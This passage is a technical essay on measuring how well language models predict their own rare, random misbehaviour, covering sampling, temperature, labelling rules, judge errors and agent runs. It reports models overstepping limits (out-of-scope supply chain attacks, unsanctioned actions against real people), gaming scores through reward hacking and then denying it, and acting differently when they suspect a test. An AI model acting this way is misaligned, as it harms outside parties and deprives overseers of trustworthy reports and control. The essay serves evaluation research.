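# Scoring a language model's predictions of its own misbehaviour when misbehaviour is rare and random

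## Asking a model whether it would misbehave on a given input

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the input. The input may be a question, a long conversation, or the working record of an agent that reads files and runs commands. On some inputs a model *misbehaves*, meaning that it produces output its developer or users do not want, such as a lie, help with a fraud or a backdoor in code. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes current models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents.

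A *self-prediction* is a model's answer, given without acting, to the question of whether or how often it would misbehave on a particular input. Most of what a model reports about itself is hard to verify, but anyone with access to the model can check a self-prediction by running the model on that input. A single run is weak evidence, because misbehaviour is usually rare and the model's output varies between runs, so how well the model appears to know itself depends on the scoring method.

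### Ask, run, compare

The experimenter shows the model an input and asks what it would do, then gives it the same input for real in a fresh context without the question. A *judge* (a person, a program or another model) decides whether the output counts as misbehaviour, and the experimenter compares that decision with the model's prediction.

Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, ran nearly the simplest form of this experiment, with refusal as the behaviour to predict. Developers often want a model to refuse, but the procedure is the same for unwanted behaviour. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics and ranged from harmless educational questions to plainly harmful demands. Two paraphrases of each request brought the total to 900 per model. Each of four models gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether it would refuse, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and rated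 the request's harmfulness, then responded to the request in a new context. A classifier sorted the responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, which Gondil merged into "refused" and "complied".

The model needs a fresh context when it responds to the input, because if it can see its own forecast that it would refuse, it may refuse merely to stay consistent. The wording of the question also matters. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked for a property of the output, such as whether it would favour the short-term or the long-term option. If they had asked for the output itself, a model could have ignored the question and continued the input. They also allowed no written reasoning before the answer. A model that reasons in writing can draft the output and read the answer off the draft, which is close to observing its behaviour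 rather than predicting it.

The same worry arises when people make the predictions. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that regulators ask an AI developer to forecast how its model will do on a new set of tests, in a monitored setting where the developer cannot run the tests first. A developer who had already run them would just be reporting results, so good forecasts would not show any understanding of the model.

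The model has to predict the judge's rule as well as its own behaviour. GPT-5.2 often declines one part of a request and helps with another, so when Gondil counted only full refusals as refusals, the accuracy of its predictions fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B's predictions barely changed (80.0% to 79.7%). *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested models from six laboratories on nine kinds of behaviour, some of which could be scored without judgement. In a simulated airline help desk, for example, a program checks whether the agent made a booking change that the airline's policy forbids. One fixed model graded the open-ended responses, except its own, which a second model graded. Blandfort and Pawar also point out that predicting some verdicts takes more than self-knowledge. To predict whether its answer to an exam question will be correct, for instance,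 a model has to know the right answer as well as its own.

### Why ask, when one could run the model

Binder and colleagues raise an objection to their own tasks, which is that one can find out what a model does on an input by running it. This is often better than asking, but Blandfort and Pawar note that long interactions with tools and several parties are expensive to build and hard to measure faithfully, and Chan notes that real-world conditions vary too much for anyone to test them all. Rare misbehaviour also takes many runs to detect, whereas asking takes one short answer. If a model misbehaves on an input once in a thousand runs, a hundred runs will show no misbehaviour about nine times in ten. Experimenters can both ask and run the model on some inputs, then use the results to judge how far to trust its answers on inputs where running it is impractical.

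The more ambitious hope behind the experiment is that a model could report which inputs would make it misbehave. An agent may write clean code for one customer but plant a backdoor when given a slightly different task. The model may in some sense know this about itself, in which case an honest model would disclose the second task on request. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the search for such inputs as a subproblem of its alignment research, called "eliciting bad contexts". Separating out this problem would give interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, a narrower goal than explaining a whole network, and researchers on oversight methods could assume the problem solved and work in parallel. Anyone with a candidate input can confirm it by running the model, whereas most questions about a model's knowledge have no such check. The need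 may grow, since the mentor in MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team*, a description of projects in a research training programme, expects misaligned behaviour to become hard to find and calls for tests that adapt as they search.

It is an open question whether models know how they would behave on a given input. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models made broadly harmful by further training described themselves as more harmful, with no examples in the prompt, and that these descriptions shifted back after corrective training. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that a model's self-description may not match its behaviour, depending on the subject matter of the harmful training. Both results concern a model's general description of itself. Predicting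 its behaviour on one particular input is harder, and *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* gives a reason to expect models to fail at it, since some misaligned systems may act on heuristics and be unable to predict what they would do in a different context.

A model may also give a false answer for reasons other than ignorance. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the testing organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores and disavowed such strategies when asked. So a model's "no" is weak evidence until somebody has checked answers of that kind against behaviour. It is a separate question whether the model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider would.

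### Recognising a dangerous input and producing one

Eliciting a bad context in the full sense means producing it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that do this by modifying text. A successful method has to bring out the behaviour while keeping the text fluent, and the paper reports that the leading methods struggle to do both.

Recognizing a dangerous input is easier than composing one. The input already exists, perhaps in a log of past use, and the model only has to say whether it is dangerous. A model might therefore spot such inputs reliably even if it is very bad at composing them. This skill would be useful on its own, because a developer could have the model rank a million logged inputs by how dangerous they seem, then run it many times on the top thousand.

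Recognising a bad input is also easier to score than finding one. In a recognition test, every input, including the harmless ones, has a correct answer that the experimenter can look for. When a search for a bad input fails, nobody can tell whether there was none or the search was poor. Even a successful search may reveal little about the inputs a model will receive in ordinary use, because an attacker with enough freedom to optimise the text can get bad output from many models.

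There are other ways to recognise dangerous inputs besides asking the model. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* describes probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal representation of an input to predict, before the model produces a word, how it will behave. Despite the paper's title, this is not self-prediction in the sense used here, because the model isn't answering a question. A probe's predictions can still be scored in the same way.

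### Sampling, temperature and seed

A language model builds its output one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called *sampling*, and adds it to the text. An early draw can affect all the text that follows, so the same model may refuse a request on one run and give full instructions on another.

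*Temperature* is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. If the model gives token *i* the raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

Suppose a model can produce only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 98.8% and 1.2%, and at temperature 2 they become 75% and 25%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the more likely token approaches 100%, and software implements a temperature of exactly 0 by always choosing that token. A model's rate of misbehaviour is therefore defined only for a given temperature.

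The *seed* is the starting number for the computer's random-number generator. With the same seed, input and settings, the generator repeats its draws and the model, in principle, repeats its output, while a new seed gives a new draw.

With the settings fixed, each input *x* has a *misbehaviour rate* *p*(*x*), the probability that the model's output on *x* shows the unwanted behaviour. Experimenters can only estimate this rate. If they run the model 20 times on *x* and the judge marks 3 outputs as misbehaviour, the *measured rate* is 15%. For most of their tests, Binder and colleagues removed the randomness by running the model once per input at temperature 0, so each input either produced the behaviour or did not. To compare whole distributions, they drew 20 samples at temperature 1. The experimenter has to choose and defend the number of runs and the rule that together determine the "true"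 answer.

### Four outcomes

A yes/no prediction and a single run can combine in four ways.

| | The model misbehaves | The model does not misbehave |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted "yes"** | hit | false alarm |
| **Predicted "no"** | miss | correct rejection |

The terms come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals. Gondil applies them to refusal rather than misbehaviour. They distinguish kinds of error that a single accuracy figure combines. In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 had 60 false alarms and only 3 misses, whereas GPT-5.2 had 45 false alarms and 55 misses. When predicting misbehaviour, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm, because it lets a dangerous input through rather than just wasting some checking. Chan makes a similar point about developers' forecasts, where overestimating a model's safety may do more harm than underestimating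 it.

Because the output is random, whether a prediction turns out to be correct depends partly on chance. If a model misbehaves on 30% of runs with a given input and answers "yes" when asked whether it would, that answer is a hit on those runs and a false alarm on the other 70%, even though the model has the same information every time.

### The form of the answer

A plain "no" is consistent with a misbehaviour rate of 0.1% or of 40%. Gondil's confidence scale recovers some of this detail. Blandfort and Pawar ask for the rate directly, with the question "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you" take the action. In another version, they show the model the exact test item and ask for its probability of taking the action there. Both versions require a whole percentage from 0 to 100, which is too coarse for rare events. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs must either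 round down to 0 or report 1%, ten times its true rate.

An experimenter can also get a graded answer from a yes/no question by asking it many times at a temperature above 0 and taking the share of "yes" replies. Alternatively, the experimenter can read the probability that the model assigns to the token "yes". This takes only one query, but the provider must disclose token probabilities. When the whole reply is one token and the temperature is 1, the share of "yes" replies approaches this probability as the number of repetitions grows.

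The share of "yes" answers a model gives when asked whether it would misbehave on an input can look like a stated percentage, but it need not mean the same thing. A model that knows exactly that it misbehaves in 2% of runs can sensibly answer "no" every time, which makes its share of "yes" 0. The share equals the misbehaviour rate only if the model answers as though it had played through one run and reported what happened. Binder and colleagues give an example of this second kind of answer, in which a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. Asked for the second letter of its answer, an ideal self-predictor would say "a" 70% of the time. Anyone who scores the frequency of "yes" as a probability assumes that the model answers in this way.

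Blandfort and Pawar also tried indirect questions that don't require the model to admit to misbehaviour. In a forced choice, the model picks which of two situations is more likely to bring out the behaviour, so its answers rank situations but don't give rates. In a list experiment, a technique from survey research, the model reports only how many actions on a list it would take, and the experimenter compares the counts for lists with and without the sensitive action. The list experiment recovered no usable signal.

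### An example set with known rates

Nobody knows the true misbehaviour rates in real experiments, so it is hard to see what a score rewards. The example below uses made-up numbers to avoid this problem. It has 10,000 inputs in three groups, and every input within a group has the same misbehaviour rate.

| Group | Inputs | Misbehaviour rate | Expected misbehaviours, one run per input |
|---|---|---|---|
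| A | 9,000 | 0.1% | 9 |
| B | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| C | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 10,000 | | 57 |

Running the model once on every input produces 57 misbehaviours on average, a *base rate* (the share of positive cases) of 0.57%. The count varies from pass to pass, with a standard deviation of about 7. Group C makes up 1% of the inputs but accounts for more than half of the expected misbehaviour. Each input in group A rarely leads to misbehaviour, but the group is so large that it still contributes 9 of the expected cases, which an observer can't distinguish from the others.

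Four predictors give a probability of misbehaviour for each input.

| Predictor | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1% | 2% | 30% |
| Denier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Alarmist | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Peer | 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The *exact* predictor gives the true rates. It represents complete self-knowledge, but it cannot predict which of the 100 inputs in group C will lead to misbehaviour on the next run, because that depends on the random draw.

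The *denier* always answers 0. Some real models come close to this. Blandfort and Pawar found near-constant denial on several behaviours, including in blackmail and leaking scenarios where the model was given the full text of the situation.

The *alarmist* puts the three groups in the right order but overestimates misbehaviour in all of them. Its figures imply 810 misbehaviours in one pass, against an expected 57. In Gondil's experiment, Llama 3.1 405B similarly predicted refusal far too often, though it separated the requests it would refuse from the rest about as well as the Claude models did.

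The *peer* is a different model that predicts the behaviour of the model under test. It predicts group A correctly and identifies the 1,000 suspicious inputs in groups B and C, but it cannot tell B from C. It therefore gives all 1,000 the average rate for the two groups, which is 4.8%, or 48 expected misbehaviours. Its forecast of the total is exactly right, but it cannot pick out the 100 most dangerous inputs.

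## Defining the true answer by repeated sampling

A model has a 2% misbehaviour rate on inputs from group B of the example set. When asked whether it would misbehave on one of these inputs, it answers "no". The experimenter then runs the model once on that input, and it misbehaves. Whether the "no" was wrong depends on how the true answer is defined.

Whether "no" was a good answer depends on what the experimenter asked. If the question was about the next run, "no" was the best answer available because it had a 98% chance of being right, even though the model then misbehaved. If the question was whether the behaviour would appear in the next 100 runs, "no" was a poor answer, because a behaviour with a 2% rate appears at least once in 100 runs 87% of the time. If the question was whether the model misbehaves routinely, say in more than one run in ten, "no" was correct, and a single bad output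 does not change that. The question "would you misbehave on this input?" allows all three readings, so the experimenter has to choose one before scoring the answers.

### The misbehaviour rate as an expected value

The best answer to each of these questions follows from a single number. Let *M*(·|*x*) be the distribution of outputs that the model produces on input *x* under fixed sampling settings. Let *h*(*y*; *x*) be the judge's verdict on output *y*, coded 1 for misbehaviour and 0 for anything else. The misbehaviour rate is the expected value of the verdict:

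*p*(*x*) = E<sub>*y*∼*M*(·|*x*)</sub>[*h*(*y*; *x*)] = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *M*(*y*|*x*) *h*(*y*; *x*).

The true answer for a query is the total probability of all the outputs that the judge would mark as misbehaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this quantity the query's elicitation probability, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) calls it query-risk.

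The judge's verdict is part of the definition of *p*(*x*), so changing the judge can change *p*(*x*) even when the model stays the same. Many judges give a graded score, and the experimenter then applies a cut-off. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests scores each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted an output as harmful if it scored at least 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given rates at least as high. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) lowers the cut-off step by step so that more outputs count as the rare event.

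The rate also applies only to the exact wording of the input. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated a rate for every version. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, had an estimated rate of about one in a million on one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% on the worst of its 25 paraphrases. A model given only a summary or reworded copy of an input is therefore predicting its behaviour on a different input.

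Some research on rare behaviour averages over inputs instead of outputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the probability

Pr<sub>*x*∼*D*</sub>[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1],

where *D* is a distribution of inputs and *C* is a yes-or-no property of the output. Their models run at temperature 0, so only the choice of input is random. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also estimates the probability of a severe response over a distribution of prompts, and removes the randomness in the output for all its open-weight models. Figures of this kind help a developer predict how many incidents to expect, but they don't show which inputs cause them. The average rate over the example set is 0.57%. A set in which every input had a rate of 0.57% would have the same average, and there would be nothing in it for a self-prediction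 to recognise.

### Turning rates into labels

Many scores require each input to be labelled positive or negative, so the experimenter has to choose a labelling rule. This rule determines how many positives the example set contains.

| Label | An input is positive if | Practical question | Expected share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample | one sampled output misbehaves | What will happen on the next run? | 0.57% |
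| Any-in-100 | at least one of 100 sampled outputs misbehaves | Will the behaviour appear over many repeated runs? | 17.4% |
| Threshold, 10% | *p*(*x*) is above 10% | Does the model fail routinely on this input? | 1% |
| Threshold, 1% | *p*(*x*) is above 1% | Does it fail more often than a strict limit allows? | 10% |

A *single-sample label* records what one user would have seen. It takes little compute, and its average over many inputs is an unbiased estimate of the average misbehaviour rate. But the label for any one input depends partly on chance, which limits the score of even a predictor that gives the exact rate for every input.

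An *any-in-k label* asks whether the behaviour appears at least once in *k* independent runs, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − *p*(*x*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *k* = 100, the probability that an input is labelled positive is 9.5% in group A, 86.7% in group B and practically 100% in group C. The expected numbers of positives are 857, 781 and 100. Nearly half of the positives come from group A, the safest group, because it is so large. A predictor that flags exactly the inputs in group C would find only 6% of the positives, compared with 53% under single-sample labels.

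The experimenter should choose *k*, the number of runs per input, to match the intended use, such as the number of times an attacker could repeat a request. The share of positives in the example set is 3.5% with 10 runs per input and 67% with 1,000. With enough runs, every input with a misbehaviour rate above zero becomes positive, so the label no longer distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 30%.

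Real models show the same growth. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once at temperature 0. When they drew 10,000 samples per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition may not account for the whole difference, because the temperature changed too, but the shares also rose steadily with more samples at temperature 1.

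The choice of *k* can change which of two models looks safer. In the same experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when few samples were drawn per request, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. As a hypothetical example, suppose one model misbehaves half the time on 2% of inputs and never on the rest, while another misbehaves once in a thousand runs on every input. If each input is labelled from a single sample, 1% of inputs are positive for the first model and 0.1% for the second. If an input is labelled positive when any of 1,000 samples shows misbehaviour, the figures are 2% and 63%.

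A *threshold label* depends only on an input's rate of misbehaviour, so it is not random by definition. In practice, an input close to the threshold can be mislabelled if its rate is measured from too few runs. The label also discards information. With a threshold of 10%, inputs with rates of 0.1% and 9% are both negative, although misbehaviour is 90 times as likely on the second. For the model in the opening case, "no" is correct with a threshold of 10% but wrong with one of 1%.

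The experimenter can also skip labels and compare a numerical prediction with the rate itself. The rate determines how many incidents to expect if an input recurs, and the chance of a positive under any of the other rules. However, measuring it can take many samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* reports a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 for a story-writing task, so the budget of 1,048,576 direct samples would contain about 13 hits. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that measured failure rates on identical prompts began near zero and settled only after a moderate number of samples.

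### Forecasting a deployment from the rates

A developer may test a thousand inputs, see no misbehaviour and then process millions more with the deployed model. Jones and colleagues asked how far the rates in a small test set can predict behaviour at that scale. They defined three quantities for *n* inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set.

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest rate among the *n* inputs, max *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*). In 100 random draws from the example set it is 30% whenever the draws include an input from group C, which happens 63% of the time.
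- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose rate exceeds a threshold. This is the base rate of the threshold label, so at a threshold of 10% it is 1% in the example set.
- The *aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one misbehaviour when the model runs once on each input, 1 − Π(1 − *p*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)). For 100 random draws from the example set it averages 44%.

The aggregate risk can be high even when every input's rate is low. A thousand inputs from group A have an aggregate risk of 63%, although none of them misbehaves more than once in a thousand runs.

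A small test set will probably not contain the most dangerous inputs of a large deployment, so the forecast has to extrapolate. The *Gumbel-tail method* converts each rate into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which increases with the rate. It takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs scoring above it. Extending the line to a share of 1/*n* gives a forecast of the highest score among *n* inputs, which is then converted back into a rate. The method is named after a distribution from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three standard distributions. If they follow the Gumbel distribution, the line is nearly straight at the top end. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel case and support it by analogy with the regular way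 a model's errors shrink as training grows.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs divides −log *p* for the most dangerous input by the same factor. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the top one in 100 inputs has a rate of 0.1% and the top one in 1,000 has a rate of 1%. The factor is then 1.5, and the method gives forecast rates of 4.6% for the top one in 10,000 and 13% for the top one in 100,000.

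Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for harmful information on each of 19 topics. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores (a *log-normal* model), whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the highest ones. The average absolute error in the base-10 logarithm of the rate was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the baseline, which correspond to factors of about 50 and 250. The Gumbel-tail method also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error here, less often (34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline). It was more accurate on behaviour frequency too, with a log error of 0.8 compared with the baseline's 3.7, and on aggregate risk, with 1.3 compared with 2.5.

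A factor of 50 is a large error for a safety decision. Most of these forecasts also cover something narrower than the misbehaviour rate. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or one keyword within it, so the same information worded differently did not count. Angell and colleagues describe this proxy as a limitation that their own estimates remove.

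In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 outputs per request and counted those that contained a keyword. The log error for worst-query risk was 0.17, but this is not directly comparable with 1.7, because rates measured from 100 outputs cannot lie between zero and 1%, which leaves much less room for errors of several orders of magnitude. Three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 50%.

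If models are good enough at self-prediction, it could identify the input with the highest risk of misbehaviour. Even a perfect forecast of the worst-query risk would not identify that input.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far *h* has been the verdict of a judge who is always right. Suppose a real judge wrongly marks a share *f* of harmless outputs and overlooks a share *m* of misbehaving ones. Repeated sampling then converges on

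*q*(*x*) = (1 − *m*) *p*(*x*) + *f* (1 − *p*(*x*)),

and further runs only bring the measured rate closer to this wrong value. If the judge overlooks the same share everywhere, all rates shrink in proportion and the ranking of inputs survives. False positives do more damage to low rates, because they add nearly the same amount to every input however safe it is.

If the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.5% and no misses, one pass through group A produces about 45 false positives and 9 true ones, so five in six of its positives in that group are mistakes. In group C, the same judge produces fewer than one false positive on average, alongside 30 true ones. Over the whole set, the expected number of positives rises from 57 to about 107, which makes the exact predictor appear to underestimate misbehaviour by almost half.

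The damage from the judge's errors also depends on the kind of label. With any-in-100 labels, the judge has 100 chances to make a mistake on each input, and the share of positives rises from 17.4% to about 50% if the mistakes are independent. Threshold labels are affected much less. The errors raise the measured rate in group A from 0.1% to 0.6%, which is still below the 1% threshold, so every label stays correct with enough runs.

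With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would label 63% of perfectly safe requests positive. Only 17.9% of requests came out positive for Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's false positive rate on that model's answers must have been much lower, at most about one in 50,000 if its errors fell evenly across requests. This limit doesn't apply to Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers the judge may have misclassified more often. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that model judges are fallible and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that the judge fails to detect.

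Published rates for frontier models are low enough for a judge's false flags to matter. OpenAI reports a simulation on internal coding tasks to show that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks for Astra, against 73 for Sol. A judge that wrongly flagged one task in 2,000 would produce about 27 false flags. If both counts included 27 false flags, the true counts would be 7 and 46, and Astra would have misbehaved about a seventh as often as Sol instead of about half as often.

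When positives are this rare, a person can read all of them, about 107 outputs per pass in the example set, and remove the false ones. Finding misbehaviour that the judge missed is much harder, because it is among nearly 10,000 unmarked outputs.

### Inputs and runs for agents

An agent issues a command, receives a reply from its environment (a file, a web page or a message from a person) and then issues another command. The replies may also vary from run to run, so fixing the starting text no longer fixes everything the model will read.

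In UK AISI's tests before public release, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its security task in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 had fewer runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. Its rate might have been different if the reply had been a firm refusal.

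For an agent, the input *x* has to include the whole starting situation, meaning the instructions, files, tools and the rules for how the environment replies. A run is a sequence of actions and replies, each drawn at random given everything before it. The judge gives one verdict on the complete run, and *p*(*x*) is the expected verdict over the randomness of both the model and the environment. Angell and colleagues define a version of this for conversations with a simulated user and leave testing it to future work.

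On this definition, the rate describes a model in a particular environment. The rate fell substantially when AISI changed the starting situation by telling Astra that anything not listed was out of scope. AISI also warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, so the rate in a real environment could differ. To predict its own rate, Astra would have had to anticipate both the automated replies and its reactions to them.

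The experimenter can stop a run at some point and use the full record so far as the input, so that the model has to predict only its next action and not how the environment will behave. Suppose an agent's login fails in 5% of runs, and the agent looks for a stolen password in 40% of those runs and never otherwise. Its misbehaviour rate is 2% from the start of the task and 40% from the moment the login has failed. Both rates are correct, for different inputs. An agent that answers "no" at the start may do so because it expects the login to work.

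The misbehaviour rate should be the share of runs that contain misbehaviour. AISI reports running one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, with 19 actions in total. The share of runs with misbehaviour is therefore 8.2%. Dividing actions by runs gives 15.6%, which is not a probability and would exceed 100% if agents averaged more than one action per run. Neither figure is the rate for any one model, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

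The same distinction applies to cheating, which AISI defines as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of test runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI observed that models sometimes tried more than one method in a single run, but such a run counts once.

The rate of misbehaviour per run also depends on how long a run can last. An agent with a 0.1% chance of misbehaving at each step has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 200 steps, and 63% in 1,000. The experimenter therefore has to fix both the stopping rule and the starting situation, and restore that situation before every run. This may be impossible on the live internet, because an account the agent created or a message it sent in one run can still be there in the next.

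## Temperature, seeds and the number of samples

An agent's misbehaviour rate depends on its starting situation and on how long it may run. Any model's rate also depends on its settings, such as temperature. On one input, a model might misbehave in 0% of runs at temperature 0, 1% at temperature 0.7 and 5% at temperature 1. If it predicts a rate of 2%, its prediction matches the average of these three rates but is wrong at each temperature.

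### One rate per setting

The experimenter can report the three rates separately and ask the model for three predictions. This keeps all the information but divides the runs among three measurements. A forecast of incidents needs only one number, which should weight each temperature by its share of use. If 10% of requests run at temperature 0, 80% at 0.7 and 10% at 1, the weighted rate is 1.3%. The plain average of 2% is correct only for a product that uses the three temperatures equally often. The maximum of 5% is the right figure when users can set the temperature, because an attacker will pick the one with the highest rate.

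The highest measured rate among several settings tends to overestimate the true rate in that setting. Suppose ten settings all have a true rate of 1%, and the experimenter runs the model 100 times in each. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 2.7% on average, because chance will push some of them above 1%. Rerunning the setting with the highest measured rate and counting only the new runs removes this bias.

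The question put to the model should also state the temperature. The software applies the temperature after the model has computed its scores for the next token, so the input doesn't otherwise indicate which temperature is in use.

Raising the temperature does not always increase misbehaviour. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four other models and found that they complied with harmful requests least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that the models may have become too incoherent to help. The results may differ partly because the two papers measure different things. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*,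 describes the same testing method as *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* and counts gibberish as a failure, but gibberish would not count as compliance in Larsen's tests.

Under the temperature formula, lowering the temperature can also make compliance either rarer or more common. If a model's first token begins either compliance or refusal, and compliance has a probability of 10% at temperature 1, a lower temperature makes compliance rarer. If the probability is 60% at temperature 1, it rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 100% at temperature 0.

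An evaluator must also decide whether to average over different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's text) and different wordings of the request. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats temperature as something the experimenter chooses and reports, like the dose of a drug. Wordings are more like a random sample of the ways somebody might have made the request, so it makes sense to average over them if they all ask for the same thing. For agents, Messing counts differences in the surrounding software, including the tools and the system prompt, as differences in wording.

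However, an average over wordings can hide large differences between them. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that average accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, but wording can matter far more for a single input. When Angell and colleagues paraphrased the question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate jumped for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B as well as Phi-4. Between the original and the worst of 25 paraphrases, it rose from about one in eight million to 28% for Llama and from 0.02% to 45% for Qwen. The worst paraphrase was the same for Phi-4 and Qwen but different for Llama. A self-prediction should therefore be compared with an average over wordings only if the model was asked about the request in general.

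### Seeds and temperature 0

A seed selects one draw from the distribution that the setting defines, so seeds 42 to 46 at temperature 1 give five samples of the same misbehaviour rate. An experimenter who fixes the seed to make a result reproducible learns nothing from repeating the run.

Lowering the temperature also makes outputs more repeatable, but it changes what the experiment measures. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that lowering the temperature changes a model's expected score, while fixing the seed does not.

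At temperature 0 the software makes no random draw, so the misbehaviour rate on every input should be exactly 0% or 100%. In practice the output still varies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test that gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The test produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

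The variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which it adds them. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The user cannot control the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit can change which token scores highest when two have nearly the same score. The rest of the text can then differ too. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random draw.

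Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. The new code is slower. In a separate test, an improved version of it took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26.

Repeated runs of the same request can produce different text but the same behaviour. Larsen ran each request five times at temperature 0 on ordinary serving software. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. The judge's verdict changed within the five runs on 5.1% of requests for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen. A single run at temperature 0 therefore gives a fairly repeatable result, but little information about rates at other temperatures. Binder and colleagues obtained most of their true answers this way.

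The overall failure rate from repeated sampling at temperature 0 is also hard to interpret. A rate of 5.5% across many prompts could mean that every prompt fails occasionally, or that 5.5% of prompts fail every time. Self-prediction is a different task in each case, and distinguishing them requires the failure rate for each prompt.

### How often refusals flip

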